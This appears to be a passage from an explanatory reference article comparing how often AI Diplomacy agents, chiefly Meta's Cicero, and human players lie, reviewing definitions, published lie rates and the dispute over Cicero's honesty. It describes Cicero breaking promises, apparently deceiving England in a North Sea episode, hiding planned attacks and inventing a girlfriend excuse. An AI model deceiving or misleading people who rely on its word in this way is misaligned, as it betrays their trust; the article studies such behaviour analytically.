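# Do AI Diplomacy agents lie more or less than human players?

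## What is being compared when an AI and a human are said to lie in Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a board game in which negotiation matters at least as much as tactics. Each of the seven players controls a European power from before the First World War and usually goes by its name, such as France or Turkey. The game interests people who study deception because players make promises in private and, a few minutes later, commit to moves that everyone sees. Anyone with the full record can compare the promises with the moves. AI programs now play too, and the researchers who have studied them disagree sharply about how honest they are.

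### How the game works

The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each support one army or fleet. Every power starts with three units, except Russia, which has four. That leaves twelve centres unowned, and once those are taken, a power can grow only by taking centres from a neighbour. The first power to control 18 centres wins.

A turn starts with negotiation. Players talk privately in twos and threes at a table, or by private chat online. Under the rulebook from Renegade Game Studios (2023), they may say whatever they like, and no spoken or written deal is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and everyone reveals their orders at once.

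Every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a defender. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and its order must name the exact move it supports. Most of the bargaining in Diplomacy is about who will support whom.

Economists call this sort of communication cheap talk, since it uses up nothing and commits no one. Still, Calhamer (1975) argued in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that a player does better with alliances than without them, because there is some chance that the partners will keep them, and because a player with no allies makes the others suspicious and invites an early attack. But only one player can win outright, so most alliances eventually end. Players call a sudden betrayal a stab, and Calhamer advised stabbing only when the victim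 would be left unable to retaliate.

Experiments with artificial players support both parts of that advice. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that agreed on joint moves through a formal protocol. Simple agents that broke their agreements won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. But when most of the other agents punished broken agreements, these simple agents won less often than the ones that kept their word. Good players therefore have reason to tell the truth most of the time and betray others only when it helps them win, which suggests that lies should be a small share of what players say.

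### The AI players

The best-known AI player is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. Its language model writes the messages, and its planning engine picks the moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games against people and scored more than double the human average.

Later AI players are general-purpose chat models with no special training for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that turns the board into text, passes messages between the players and collects their orders. In its benchmark, the model under test always played France, a small language model played the other six powers, and no humans took part.

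### One promise, four explanations

It can be hard to say who lied, as an invented exchange shows. Suppose a Russian fleet sits in Sweden, a supply centre. Germany has a fleet in Denmark and England has one in Norway, both of which border Sweden. England writes to Germany: "Go for Sweden this turn. I'll support you there." Germany agrees and orders its fleet to Sweden. With English support, the attack would have a strength of two against one and drive the Russians out. But when the players reveal their orders, the support is missing. The attack fails, the English fleet is still in Norway, and Germany has wasted a turn.

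Did England lie? That depends on what England was planning, and when.

If England had already agreed with Russia to leave Sweden alone, and wrote to Germany to make it waste its turn, then England lied by any definition.

England may instead have meant its message when it sent it, then changed its mind five minutes later when Russia made a better offer. If England kept quiet so that Germany would go on counting on its support, it deceived Germany without sending a false message. If England simply ran out of time to tell Germany, it is hard to call the result anything worse than bad luck. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Cicero's games with people, uses a stricter definition. It counts an unannounced change of plan as deception even where the player had no deceptive intent, because the other player goes on acting on a belief that is no longer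 true. This matters particularly for Cicero because it recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

England may also have mistyped the order. It wrote that it was supporting a fleet from the Skagerrak, the sea beside Denmark, when it should have written Denmark. The support doesn't match the German move, so it fails, and the rules don't let players correct a mistake once the orders are out. Chat models are prone to such errors, and in Duffy and colleagues' tests the game engine rejected between 6 and 14% of their orders. If a second attempt also fails, the software makes the unit hold, which looks the same as declining to help. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a player who apologises for a typing error may be lying to cover a broken promise.

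Finally, the two players may have misunderstood each other. A unit can support another unit's move into a province or support a unit that is already there. Perhaps England expected the Russians to leave Sweden, and meant that it would help the German fleet hold Sweden next turn. Germany took the message as an offer to support its move into Sweden this turn. Software can make a similar mistake. In one exchange that Wongkamjan and colleagues reproduce, Italy agreed to make a move if a certain condition held, but their program left out the condition and recorded a broken promise.

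The board looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires an intent record, a log of the moves a player planned before or while negotiating. The timing of the entries matters as much as their content, which is why Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had AI agents in games other than Diplomacy state a private plan, then make a public announcement, and then act.

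### Lie, deception and broken commitment

A *lie* is a message that the sender believes is false and sends in order to mislead. This is close to the usual definition in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), that definition requires a statement the speaker believes is false, so merely leaving something out isn't lying.

*Deception* is broader than lying and covers any attempt to create a false belief, including by omission or by true statements. England could have truthfully written that a fleet in Norway can support an attack on Sweden, and let Germany draw the wrong conclusion.

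A *broken commitment* is a move that a player stated or agreed to but did not include in their submitted orders, whatever they intended. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' formal definition, a player who promises another player a move *a* and finally submits a set of orders *A* has broken the commitment if *a* is not in *A*. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a promise. In the example, *a* is the order for the Norwegian fleet to support Denmark to Sweden. *A* does not contain it, so England broke its commitment even if the omission was a mistake.

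| What happened on England's side | Lie? | Deception? | Broken commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned all along to withhold support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed its mind and kept quiet so that Germany would still attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed its mind and ran out of time to say so | No | No, though Wongkamjan and colleagues would count it | Yes |
| Mistyped the order | No | No | Yes |
| Meant to give support on a later turn | No | No | Only as Germany read the message |
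| Planned to withhold support, then gave it after all | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, England writes the promise in bad faith, then quarrels with Russia before the deadline and ends up helping Germany. The message was a lie, but comparing promises with orders misses it because the orders match the promise. This method also misses every lie that has no move in it, such as a false claim that Russia has not been in touch.

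Some promises fit none of the rows. Calhamer described players who make agreements with everyone before the first move, even conflicting ones, and decide which to keep only when they write their orders. Such a player does not exactly believe a promise is false when making it, because the player has no plan yet that the promise could contradict.

### Who decides that a message was a lie

A *self-label* is the sender's own mark, made when sending a message, of whether it is a lie. To collect these labels, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had human players talk only through a chat program that held each message until its sender had labelled it. They reasoned that outsiders cannot reliably see an intention to deceive. Their players had to choose between truth and lie, while Wongkamjan and colleagues also offered a neutral option. Peskov and colleagues gave players a definition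 of lying much like the one above, but also asked them to count a message that mixed truth and lies as a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues let players mark hedging about an alliance, or anything else that felt deceptive.

A *suspicion label* is the receiver's mark of whether a message seems to be a lie. Germany would label England's offer on reading it, before seeing any orders, so the label measures only how trustworthy England seemed. An *expert label* is a judgement by an experienced player who is neither sender nor receiver. An expert who reads the whole conversation alongside the orders may notice a pattern that Germany missed, but still has to guess what England planned.

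A *detector* is a program that flags messages as deceptive or as broken commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues built one that translates each message into a structured description of the moves it mentions, then looks for those moves in the orders. Duffy and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label messages or promises. One copy picked out the promises, and another decided whether the player had kept them.

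In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, only the human players labeled their own messages. Any comparison with Cicero therefore has to rely on the detector, the experts or Cicero's logged plans.

### What a rate leaves out

Published lying rates for Diplomacy differ in what they count as a lie and in the total they divide by. The choice of total can affect the rate more than the players' behavior does.

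Suppose England sends 50 messages in a game. Ten contain a promise about a move, and England breaks four of those promises. It never meant to keep two of the four, and it also lied once about its talks with Russia. England's *lie rate*, labelled lies divided by all messages sent, is three in 50, or 6%. Messages with broken promises make up 8% of the total. Its *betrayal rate*, the share of identified promises that were judged broken, is 40%. If England had sent another 50 messages of greetings and small talk, the first two figures would have halved and the betrayal rate would have stayed the same.

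Peskov and colleagues report lies as a share of all messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide self-labelled lies by the messages that humans sent, and suspicion labels by the messages that humans received. Duffy and colleagues report betrayals as a share of promises, and when a model seemed to have made several promises at once, they counted only the one their judge was most confident about. Duffy and colleagues' betrayal rate is therefore not directly comparable to Peskov and colleagues' human lie rate, because one is a share of promises and the other a share of messages.

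### Three claims about AI players

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had got Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this by tying each message to the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote the message, so a promise that Cicero later dropped could still have been honest by that standard.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked at transcripts of Cicero's games and called the program "an expert liar" that engaged in "premeditated deception". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and do not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. Their case against Cicero includes promises that they say it never meant to keep and alliances that it later abandoned.

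The third claim is that newer models betray often. Duffy and colleagues report that the four chat models they tracked broke between about a third and a half of their promises on average. Their judge compared the promises with the orders that followed, so a planned lie, a change of mind and a botched order could all count as betrayal.

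## How often do human players say they lie?

Researchers usually cite 5% as the share of their messages that human players say are lies, which gives a baseline for these claims. The figure comes from Peskov and colleagues, who ran twelve games between people, collected 17,289 messages and had senders say whether each one was a lie.

### The players and their pay

*Gathering Language Data Using Experts* (Peskov, 2022) reports that the players came from Diplomacy forums, in-person tournaments and board game clubs. The researchers asked recruits whether they knew the rules but did not test them. Players ranged from beginners to tournament regulars who had played more than 100 games. The average player had played over fifty and claimed to be a better than average liar. About 80% were men, and ages ranged from 18 to 64.

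The twelve games had 84 seats, but fewer than 84 people played because the researchers invited good players back. A few people's habits may therefore strongly affect the results.

Anyone who finished a game earned at least $40, and nobody dropped out. The winner got another $24, or a share of it if the game ended in a draw. There was also a $10 prize for the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender labelled as lies and the receiver believed. That prize could have raised the lie rate by rewarding players both for lying and for labelling doubtful messages as lies. Peskov and colleagues kept it small for this reason. They also monitored the games during play and found nobody who marked more than about 20% of messages as lies.

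### The question and its timing

Players entered their moves on a website, while a bot on Discord, a chat service, held their messages for labelling. The bot asked senders whether a message was truthful or intended to deceive, and receivers whether it seemed to be a lie. Players gave both labels during the negotiation, so a promise that the sender meant when writing it stays labelled as true even if the sender later broke it.

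The researchers told players that people who lie typically say what they "know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener". This strict definition doesn't quite match the choice on the screen, because a player who misled someone with a true statement intended to deceive but did not lie by the definition. When the researchers asked players what a lie looks like, some mentioned evasiveness and too many qualifications, which suggests that at least some of them had a broader idea of lying. The players' own labels probably cover all the plain lies they were willing to admit, plus an unknown amount of other deception.

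### The rates, and why the totals differ

Peskov and colleagues also used the messages to train programs that detect lies, so they divided the games into nine for training, one for tuning and two for testing. Their summary table covers only the nine training games, which had 13,132 messages, hence the smaller total of "about 13,000". *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023), a collection of deception datasets, gives both totals. Its text mentions more than 13,000 messages, but its table lists all 17,289, including 887 lies. Subtracting the training games' figures from that table's totals gives the figures for the other three games.

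| Games | Messages | Self-labelled lies | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine training games | 13,132 | 591 | 4.5% (calculated) |
| Other three games | 4,157 (calculated) | 296 (calculated) | 7.1% (calculated) |
| All twelve | 17,289 | 887 | 5.1% |

Figures marked "calculated", here and below, come from arithmetic on published counts, done for this reference.

The later paper *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 842 lies for the same twelve games, or 4.9% (calculated). The types of lie it lists add up to only 824, so someone may have swapped two digits. Whether the human rate is just under or just over 5% depends on which count is right, but the difference hardly matters because the rate varied much more between games.

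In the two test games, 207 of the 2,475 messages that the researchers analysed were lies, or 8.4% (calculated). In the one game that Peskov and colleagues describe in detail, the rate was 8%. Lies in that game peaked in 1907 on the game's calendar, when Italy, already far ahead, told each of the four remaining players that it would accept a five-way draw, but attacked instead. One player with a good opportunity can change the rate for a whole game. An AI player that lied in 7 or 8% of its messages would be within the range across these human games.

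### Lies told and lies suspected

In the nine training games, receivers marked 566 messages as lies, or 4.3% (calculated), close to the 591 that senders admitted were lies. But most of the messages receivers marked were not the ones senders had admitted to.

Peskov and colleagues show the four combinations of the two labels as a bar chart without counts, but their other results are enough to work out the counts for the two test games. Receivers caught 42 of the 207 lies and believed the other 165. Their score on a standard measure called F1 was 22.5%. F1 rewards catching lies and penalises false alarms, and it equals twice the number of lies caught, divided by the number of lies plus the number of suspicions:

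2 × 42 / (207 + suspicions) = 0.225

That makes about 166 suspicions. Since 42 were correct, the other 124 fell on truthful messages.

| Two test games | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver believed the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender labelled it a lie | 42 | 165 |
| Sender labelled it true | about 124 (calculated) | about 2,144 (calculated) |

Receivers missed four out of five lies, and three out of four of their suspicions were wrong. They labelled 88.3% of all messages correctly (42 lies and 2,144 truthful messages, out of 2,475), which the paper confusingly describes as the share of lies that humans spotted.

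People usually assumed that a message was true. In the game where Italy faked the draw, receivers suspected only 3% of messages, and most of those suspicions were wrong. The suspicion rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how often players lie, even when the two rates happen to be nearly equal.

### What the lies were about

Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the self-labelled lies into types by searching them for lists of keywords. They checked the lists in a fixed order, starting with words for moves, and put lies that matched no list under "other".

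| Type of lie | Keywords | Lies | Share of all 17,289 messages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 | 1.7% |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 | 0.2% |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 | 0.1% |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 | 0.2% |
| Other | none of the above | 459 | 2.7% |

By this count, only about a third of the lies were about moves. The rest included false apologies, false claims of uncertainty and remarks such as "I can settle for survival. Deal."

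Sorting lies by keyword is crude and produces errors in both directions. In one lie from the test games, a player claimed to be considering an aggressive line against England and said the other player's support would be helpful. The word "support" puts this message under "moves", although the sender hasn't promised to do anything. In the sample conversation on the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* page, where people can download the messages, Russia agrees with Turkey to keep out of the Black Sea and labels its own message a lie. That promise can be checked against Russia's orders, but the message has none of the keywords and would count as "other".

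The 1.7% is therefore only an estimate. Still, other evidence suggests that much of what players say contains no move to check. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' study of Cicero, trained annotators read 8,878 utterances from the same human games and wrote down any moves the speaker had in mind. They found none in 4,412, about half. Only 598 stated a move in full. In most of the others, players left out details, such as which unit they meant, because the other player could work them out from the board.

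The 5% isn't comparable to a count of broken moves. It includes false friendship and false excuses, which no order would contradict. It also leaves out promises that players meant at the time and later dropped, which a count of broken moves includes. The 1.7% is closer to such a count, but it still counts intentions, so it includes players who lied about a move but may have made it anyway.

Betrayal rates are also shares of promises rather than of all messages. If one message in ten contained a promise about a move (an invented proportion), the same 286 lies would be 1.7% of all messages but about 17% of promises.

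Wongkamjan and colleagues list the 5% human rate next to the results of their own detector, which flagged 1.4% of messages in a different set of games, and a language model, which flagged 41%. The human rate is a fair reason to doubt the 41%. It is much less useful for judging the 1.4%, because their detector only checks proposals with explicit moves and so cannot detect most of the lies counted in the 5%.

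### What self-labels miss and what they add

A player who deceives someone by staying silent leaves no message to label. There is an example in the long conversation between Italy and Germany that Peskov reproduces, which comes from the same game as the false draw. Italy, who won the prize for the most successful lies, spent much of the game coaching Germany, a beginner. Italy said it would like to feel confident that they would keep their talks private. Germany agreed, and later confided that it might work with France against England. England then told Germany that Italy had accused Germany of plotting with France. By then, Italy and Germany had exchanged more than 120 messages, and neither had labelled any of their own as a lie.

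Italy first labelled a message to Germany as a lie when it answered a complaint from Germany by saying it had encouraged both players to keep working together. A few messages later, Italy wrote that it believed every message it had sent Germany had been true, and labelled that a lie too. Going by the labels, Italy was an honest partner who told a few lies late in the game, but the labels don't cover what made Germany feel betrayed.

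True statements that mislead are also easy to miss. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top Diplomacy players deceive people on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. If such a player followed the definition strictly, their lie rate would be zero.

Each message also gets one label, regardless of length. The average message in the training games had about 21 words, but some ran to several paragraphs, and a single false sentence was enough to make the whole message a lie. In one example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, a player apologises to Turkey for a slow reply, blames a rough day, describes what Austria and Russia have said, and offers to work with anyone who is willing. The sender labelled the message a lie, and keyword matching classified it as a false excuse because it contains "sorry". But the apology may have been sincere and the offer false. A player who sent the same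 text as five messages could have labelled only one of them a lie.

Peskov and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to call their own statement a lie and would rather choose a degree of deception. They still gave players only two choices, to keep the task simple, so some half-truths must have been labelled as truths. Diplomacy players may be more willing than most people to admit lying, though, because they expect to lie and are often proud of it, and these players could win money for it. People who later played alongside Cicero had a neutral option and a broader definition of lying, and labelled 4.3% of their messages as lies (calculated), but the conditions were too different to show the effect of the neutral option.

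Senders had to label each message before the bot would deliver it, but they could still choose "truth" out of habit. Receivers could leave a message unlabelled, and did so in fewer than 10% of cases, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which describes this dataset despite its title.

Some labels were jokes or errors. Early in their conversation, Germany excused a slow reply by saying it had been away brewing lagers. Italy replied that it would give this a thumbs down, though it didn't think Germany had meant to deceive anyone. But in the published transcript, the lager message has a "truth" label, and the next message, an offer to attack Austria, is marked as a suspected lie. Italy's joke label seems to have ended up on the wrong message. Later Italy told Germany, "You are my favorite." Germany marked this as a lie and said so, because Austria was obviously the favourite.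 These are suspicion labels, but the same players also labelled their own messages, and may not always have done so more seriously.

Players also knew the researchers were interested in lying, and had to think about it every time they sent a message. This could have made them more careful to be truthful, or encouraged them to lie more in a game that offered a prize for it. The researchers used the labels in all twelve games, so without unlabelled games for comparison, it is impossible to tell which effect was stronger.

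## Why do Meta and its critics disagree about whether Cicero lies?

Cicero has no self-reported lie rate to compare with the 5% for humans, so the two sides rely on other evidence about its honesty. Meta's researchers cite the program's design, while Park and colleagues cite transcripts in which Cicero promised one thing and then did or proposed another. Both can be right about their evidence because Cicero's plan can change seconds after it sends a message.

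### How Cicero decides what to write

Cicero starts by choosing its moves. Its planning engine uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do this turn, then picks the orders that should serve Cicero best. It settles on one set of orders at a time, so it never has one plan for Germany and a different one for England. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this is meant to keep Cicero's words consistent with its behavior.

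Next, Cicero looks for moves that the player it is about to write to might plausibly make, and picks the one that would help Cicero most. This half of the plan is therefore closer to a request than a forecast. Meta calls the two halves together an "intent".

A language model then turns the plan into candidate messages. In an example from *CICERO*, Meta AI's 2022 announcement, Cicero plays France and plans for England to support its move into Burgundy. It might write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

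Several filters check candidate messages before Cicero sends one. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense. Another filter uses a model that predicts a player's orders from their conversations, and it rejects any message that would make Cicero's planned orders look much less likely.

When the negotiation ends, Cicero plays the latest of the plans it has recalculated along the way.

These controls are imperfect. Two expert players on Meta's team judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations they had picked as interesting, and found that 92.9% fitted the plan, leaving nine that did not (calculated). In another check, annotators read 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero played against people, and found that 20, or 2% (calculated), did not match the plan. The plan filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%), but also rejected 24% of the other messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge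 that the finished program occasionally contradicted its plans too.

The 2% figure is the closest thing to a lie rate that Meta published, but it doesn't measure how often Cicero lies. A mismatch may be a language model error, and the count leaves out every promise that matched Cicero's plan at the time but that it later broke.

### Learning honesty from players who lie

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games, some of which were lies. To teach the model to write from a plan, the researchers had to pair each message with the plan behind it, but nobody had recorded what the players were planning. The orders the players submitted were a poor substitute. If England promised support and then attacked, a model trained on that message and those orders would learn to promise support when planning an attack.

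The researchers instead trained a second model to work out which moves a message pointed to. To train it on players who had kept their word, they gave each turn a "lie score", the probability, according to an early version of the dialogue model, that someone would open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The resemblance to the human lie rate is a coincidence, since the researchers chose the cut-off and it counts turns rather than messages. The score is also a rough guide to lying, since it could be high when a player honestly changed plans and low when nobody noticed a lie.

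Meta used this "truthful" subset only to train the model that matched messages with moves, though Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on it and mention it as one of Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest. The model that writes Cicero's messages also learned from the lies, but Meta paired each lie with the moves it seemed to promise. England's false offer became an example of how to offer support when you mean to give it. On a small test set that Meta's researchers labelled by hand, the matching method found the right moves 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

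This is a clever way to get honest promises from dishonest data, but it only works for statements about moves. If a player lied that a phone call had delayed their reply, no choice of moves could make that message an honest example.

### How honest messages can end in a broken promise

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and offers to end the fight. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero pulls its fleet back. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts an attack and uses the same fleet to attack Edinburgh. The offer may have been sincere, and nobody would blame Cicero for dropping it after that reply.

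Other changes of plan are harder to excuse, because Cicero can drop a promise for quite a small gain. When it compares possible sets of orders, it adds two numbers for each:

expected score + 0.003 × log(probability that a human would give these orders after this conversation)

The second number makes Cicero more likely to do what it has said it will do. Suppose, for illustration, that the promised orders have a probability of 90% and an attack on the same player has a probability of 1%. The promised orders then have an advantage of 0.003 × log(90), or about 0.014, over the attack. The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average score is 0.143. Cicero will therefore attack if it expects that to raise its score by more than about a tenth of the average.

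Cicero may also drop a promise without telling the other player, because a separate model decides when it writes and to whom, and that model doesn't see the plan. The developers added rules that make Cicero contact everyone in the first two years of the game, and later contact players it plans to cooperate with. None of the rules Brown and colleagues describe makes it write to a player because it has dropped a promise to them.

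One filter may even discourage Cicero from warning a player it plans to attack. The filter scores each candidate message by estimating how it would affect the recipient's actions and how well Cicero's planned orders would then turn out. If the scores of eight candidates differ enough, the filter discards the three lowest. When Cicero is planning to attack the recipient, a message that reveals the attack will tend to score badly. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they will play rock. Hiding an attack is ordinary play against an enemy, but it is deception by omission when the other player is relying on Cicero's promise, even if every message Cicero sends is true.

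Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to what it will do. Its planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the turns after that. "I'll help you next year" therefore reflects what a human player might do next. The plan filter also checks only Cicero's orders for the current turn.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Gwern, a writer on AI, who argued that "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". Gwern suspected that training might have taught Cicero to prefer sincere-sounding statements that later make a profitable betrayal possible. Cicero's design makes this hard to do over several turns. Cicero learned the value of positions by playing against itself without messages, because generating them would have taken too much computation, and it did not model how a message would affect a relationship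 later in the game. The suspicion is more plausible within a single turn, because the filter favors messages that lead the recipient to act in ways that suit Cicero's plan.

### What the developers claimed

Mike Lewis, one of the developers, tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages corresponded to what it currently planned to do, though it sometimes changes those plans. In a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, a team member posting from the MetaAI_Official account wrote that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident. Goff could see Cicero's plans alongside its messages, and reported that the messages matched the plans when Cicero sent them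 and that the plans changed afterwards.

These claims are about intention, so Cicero could break any number of promises without contradicting them. Some readers took them to mean that Cicero keeps its word. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that human players often go back on their deals and that Cicero does not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has played Diplomacy online, read the design more accurately in *On the Diplomacy AI*, writing that Cicero does not mislead on purpose but "will absolutely go back on its word". Mowshowitz argued that an opponent who knew this could exploit it by checking in with Cicero every turn.

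The team did not claim that Cicero never deceives anyone. Noam Brown, another developer, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that deception "exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out its most extreme forms. Early versions had been more deceptive and had played badly. Brown also said that Cicero would strategically leave out information, such as when it planned an attack. Adam Lerer, also on the team, said they gave up on deception because Cicero couldn't judge how much a lie would reduce later cooperation. The developers seem to have wanted Cicero to be honest at least partly because it won more that way.

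Park and colleagues quote the paper's phrase "largely honest and helpful" and Lewis's "never intentionally backstab", and argue that neither is true. Their quotation from Lewis leaves out the words "designed to" and the sentence about Cicero changing its mind, although they address that defence in their main example.

### The North Sea promise

That example comes from a game in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues report that Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

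The LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero* goes through the same messages and examines what Cicero would have had to be planning at each point.

| What Cicero wrote | Its plan if it meant to trick England | Its plan if it kept changing its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Germany which of them should move to the North Sea | Attack England | Attack England, or undecided |
| Promised England support there | Attack England | Support England |
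| Told Germany to move in, and that England thought it had French support | Attack England | Attack England |

The account in the right-hand column is possible, since a friendly message from England could have changed Cicero's plan before the promise. The essay concedes this but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. Most people would agree if the player were human, because human plans don't usually reverse twice in one short negotiation. But that inference depends on how people plan, and Cicero's plans can change much more easily.

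Another possibility is that the language model made a mistake. The promise to England was conditional, but Cicero's plans contain only definite orders and can't represent a condition such as "if anyone invades". The model may have written a reassuring sentence that didn't reflect the plan, and the filter may have missed it, as it missed seven of the 20 mismatches in Meta's test (calculated).

Only a record of what Cicero intended when it made the promise could show whether the promise was a lie. It is much easier to show that Cicero deceived England, because by the last message it was helping to arrange the attack and had described England's mistaken belief to Germany. Nothing in Park and colleagues' account suggests that Cicero corrected that belief. The essay compares this to someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a job in another town. That person can be forgiven for changing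 plans, but not for saying nothing about it for weeks.

Meta's explanation that Cicero changes its mind dates from 2022, before Park and colleagues published their examples. It is a general defence and doesn't account for this sequence of messages.

### Two broken agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, which both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it suggested to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan would be a natural explanation, because the agreement came first, but the messages don't show whether Cicero was already planning to attack when it agreed. The later proposal shows that it was willing to abandon the agreement. However, Park and colleagues describe only the messages, and checking whether Cicero broke the agreement would also require the orders.

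*We need to talk about Cicero* also mentions that when Cicero writes that it will keep a province demilitarized, it may just be producing the phrase that successful players tend to use in that position. If so, Cicero might not be lying, but the other player still reads the phrase as a promise.

In another game Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia by attacking. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues present this answer as Cicero explaining its deception.

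The answer is weak evidence for either side, because it doesn't show that Cicero planned the attack when it made the agreement or that fear of Russia was the real reason. Cicero does predict other players' moves, so it may really have predicted an attack from Russia. But Bakhtin and colleagues write that their plans gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions, and Brown and colleagues name explaining the reasons for a set of moves as one of its common weaknesses. The language model was trained on many excuses from human players and could produce a believable one whatever the planner had calculated.

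### The girlfriend on the phone

The last example, which doesn't involve moves, came after Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. They credit the example to Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, who shared it in 2022.

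The statement was false, and no change of plan could explain it. It is less clear whether it was a lie, meaning a message the sender believes is false. Brown and colleagues describe invented remarks about personal life, earlier games and website problems as a known fault. People often talk about these things during games, and the language model imitated them without any facts to base its remarks on. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem, including "timezone" and "internet", but this didn't catch everything. The plan filter didn't catch the statement either, because a phone call doesn't make any set of orders more or less likely.

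Comparing promises with orders would also miss the message, whereas a human player who invented a phone call could label it a lie. Counting only lies about moves for Cicero, but every kind of lie for humans, would make Cicero look more honest than it was.

Cicero's opponents also hadn't been told that one of the players in their game was an AI. The website said that it took part in AI research, but Meta's researchers deliberately did not identify Cicero during the games. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they worried that players would treat it differently if they knew. In earlier experiments without chat, some people had tried to find the AI so that they could attack it. The researchers told all the players afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers chose to conceal Cicero's identity, so the concealment doesn't belong in Cicero's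 lie rate. But Cicero added a specific falsehood to that concealment when it claimed to have a girlfriend.

### Examples without a rate

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If it had lied as often as the people in Peskov and colleagues' games, about 270 of those messages would have been lies (calculated). Park and colleagues describe four episodes, not all of them necessarily from these games. These refute the claim that Cicero always keeps its word, but the total number of lies could be far below or far above 270. Park told Courthouse News in 2024 that he and his colleagues had found "many examples" of systematic deception, but that doesn't give a total either. Because Park and colleagues were looking for deception when they chose their examples, the share of bad behavior in what they published doesn't show how common it was in Cicero's play.

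A full count from the public transcripts would also miss some conversations. According to *diplomacy cicero*, Meta's page for the program's code, the released games include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. If players who felt betrayed were less likely to agree, the transcripts would make Cicero look more honest than it was.

Meta's case has the same weakness. The developers may have intended every message to match a plan, but that doesn't show how many messages did in the league games, or how many promises Cicero kept when it submitted its orders. Goff's observation is more direct evidence because he watched the plans, but he didn't give a count.

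Neither Meta nor Park and colleagues compared Cicero with its 82 human opponents in the league. Those players negotiated under the same five-minute limit and had the same reasons to abandon a deal, so they must have broken promises too. Neither side counted how often they did, so the dispute can't settle whether Cicero was more or less honest than they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran new games with Cicero and people together to measure the honesty of both.

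## What happened when Cicero and humans were measured in the same games?

Wongkamjan and colleagues provided the comparison missing from the dispute over Cicero by running 24 games in which people and copies of Cicero played together, and checking everyone's promises the same way. Humans broke commitments in a larger share of their messages than Cicero did, and the researchers concluded that humans are more deceptive. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages, and the number of broken commitments per player was nearly the same.

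### The games

Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the remaining powers, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. Some people played more than once. The researchers recruited players on Diplomacy forums, including ones on Reddit and Discord, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They don't mention any prize for successful lies like the one Peskov and colleagues offered.

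Games typically ended after 14 movement turns. Each turn lasted ten minutes, twice the limit in Meta's league. Players knew from the start that they were playing against a bot, but not which powers it controlled, and the researchers asked them to guess. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 would be perfect.

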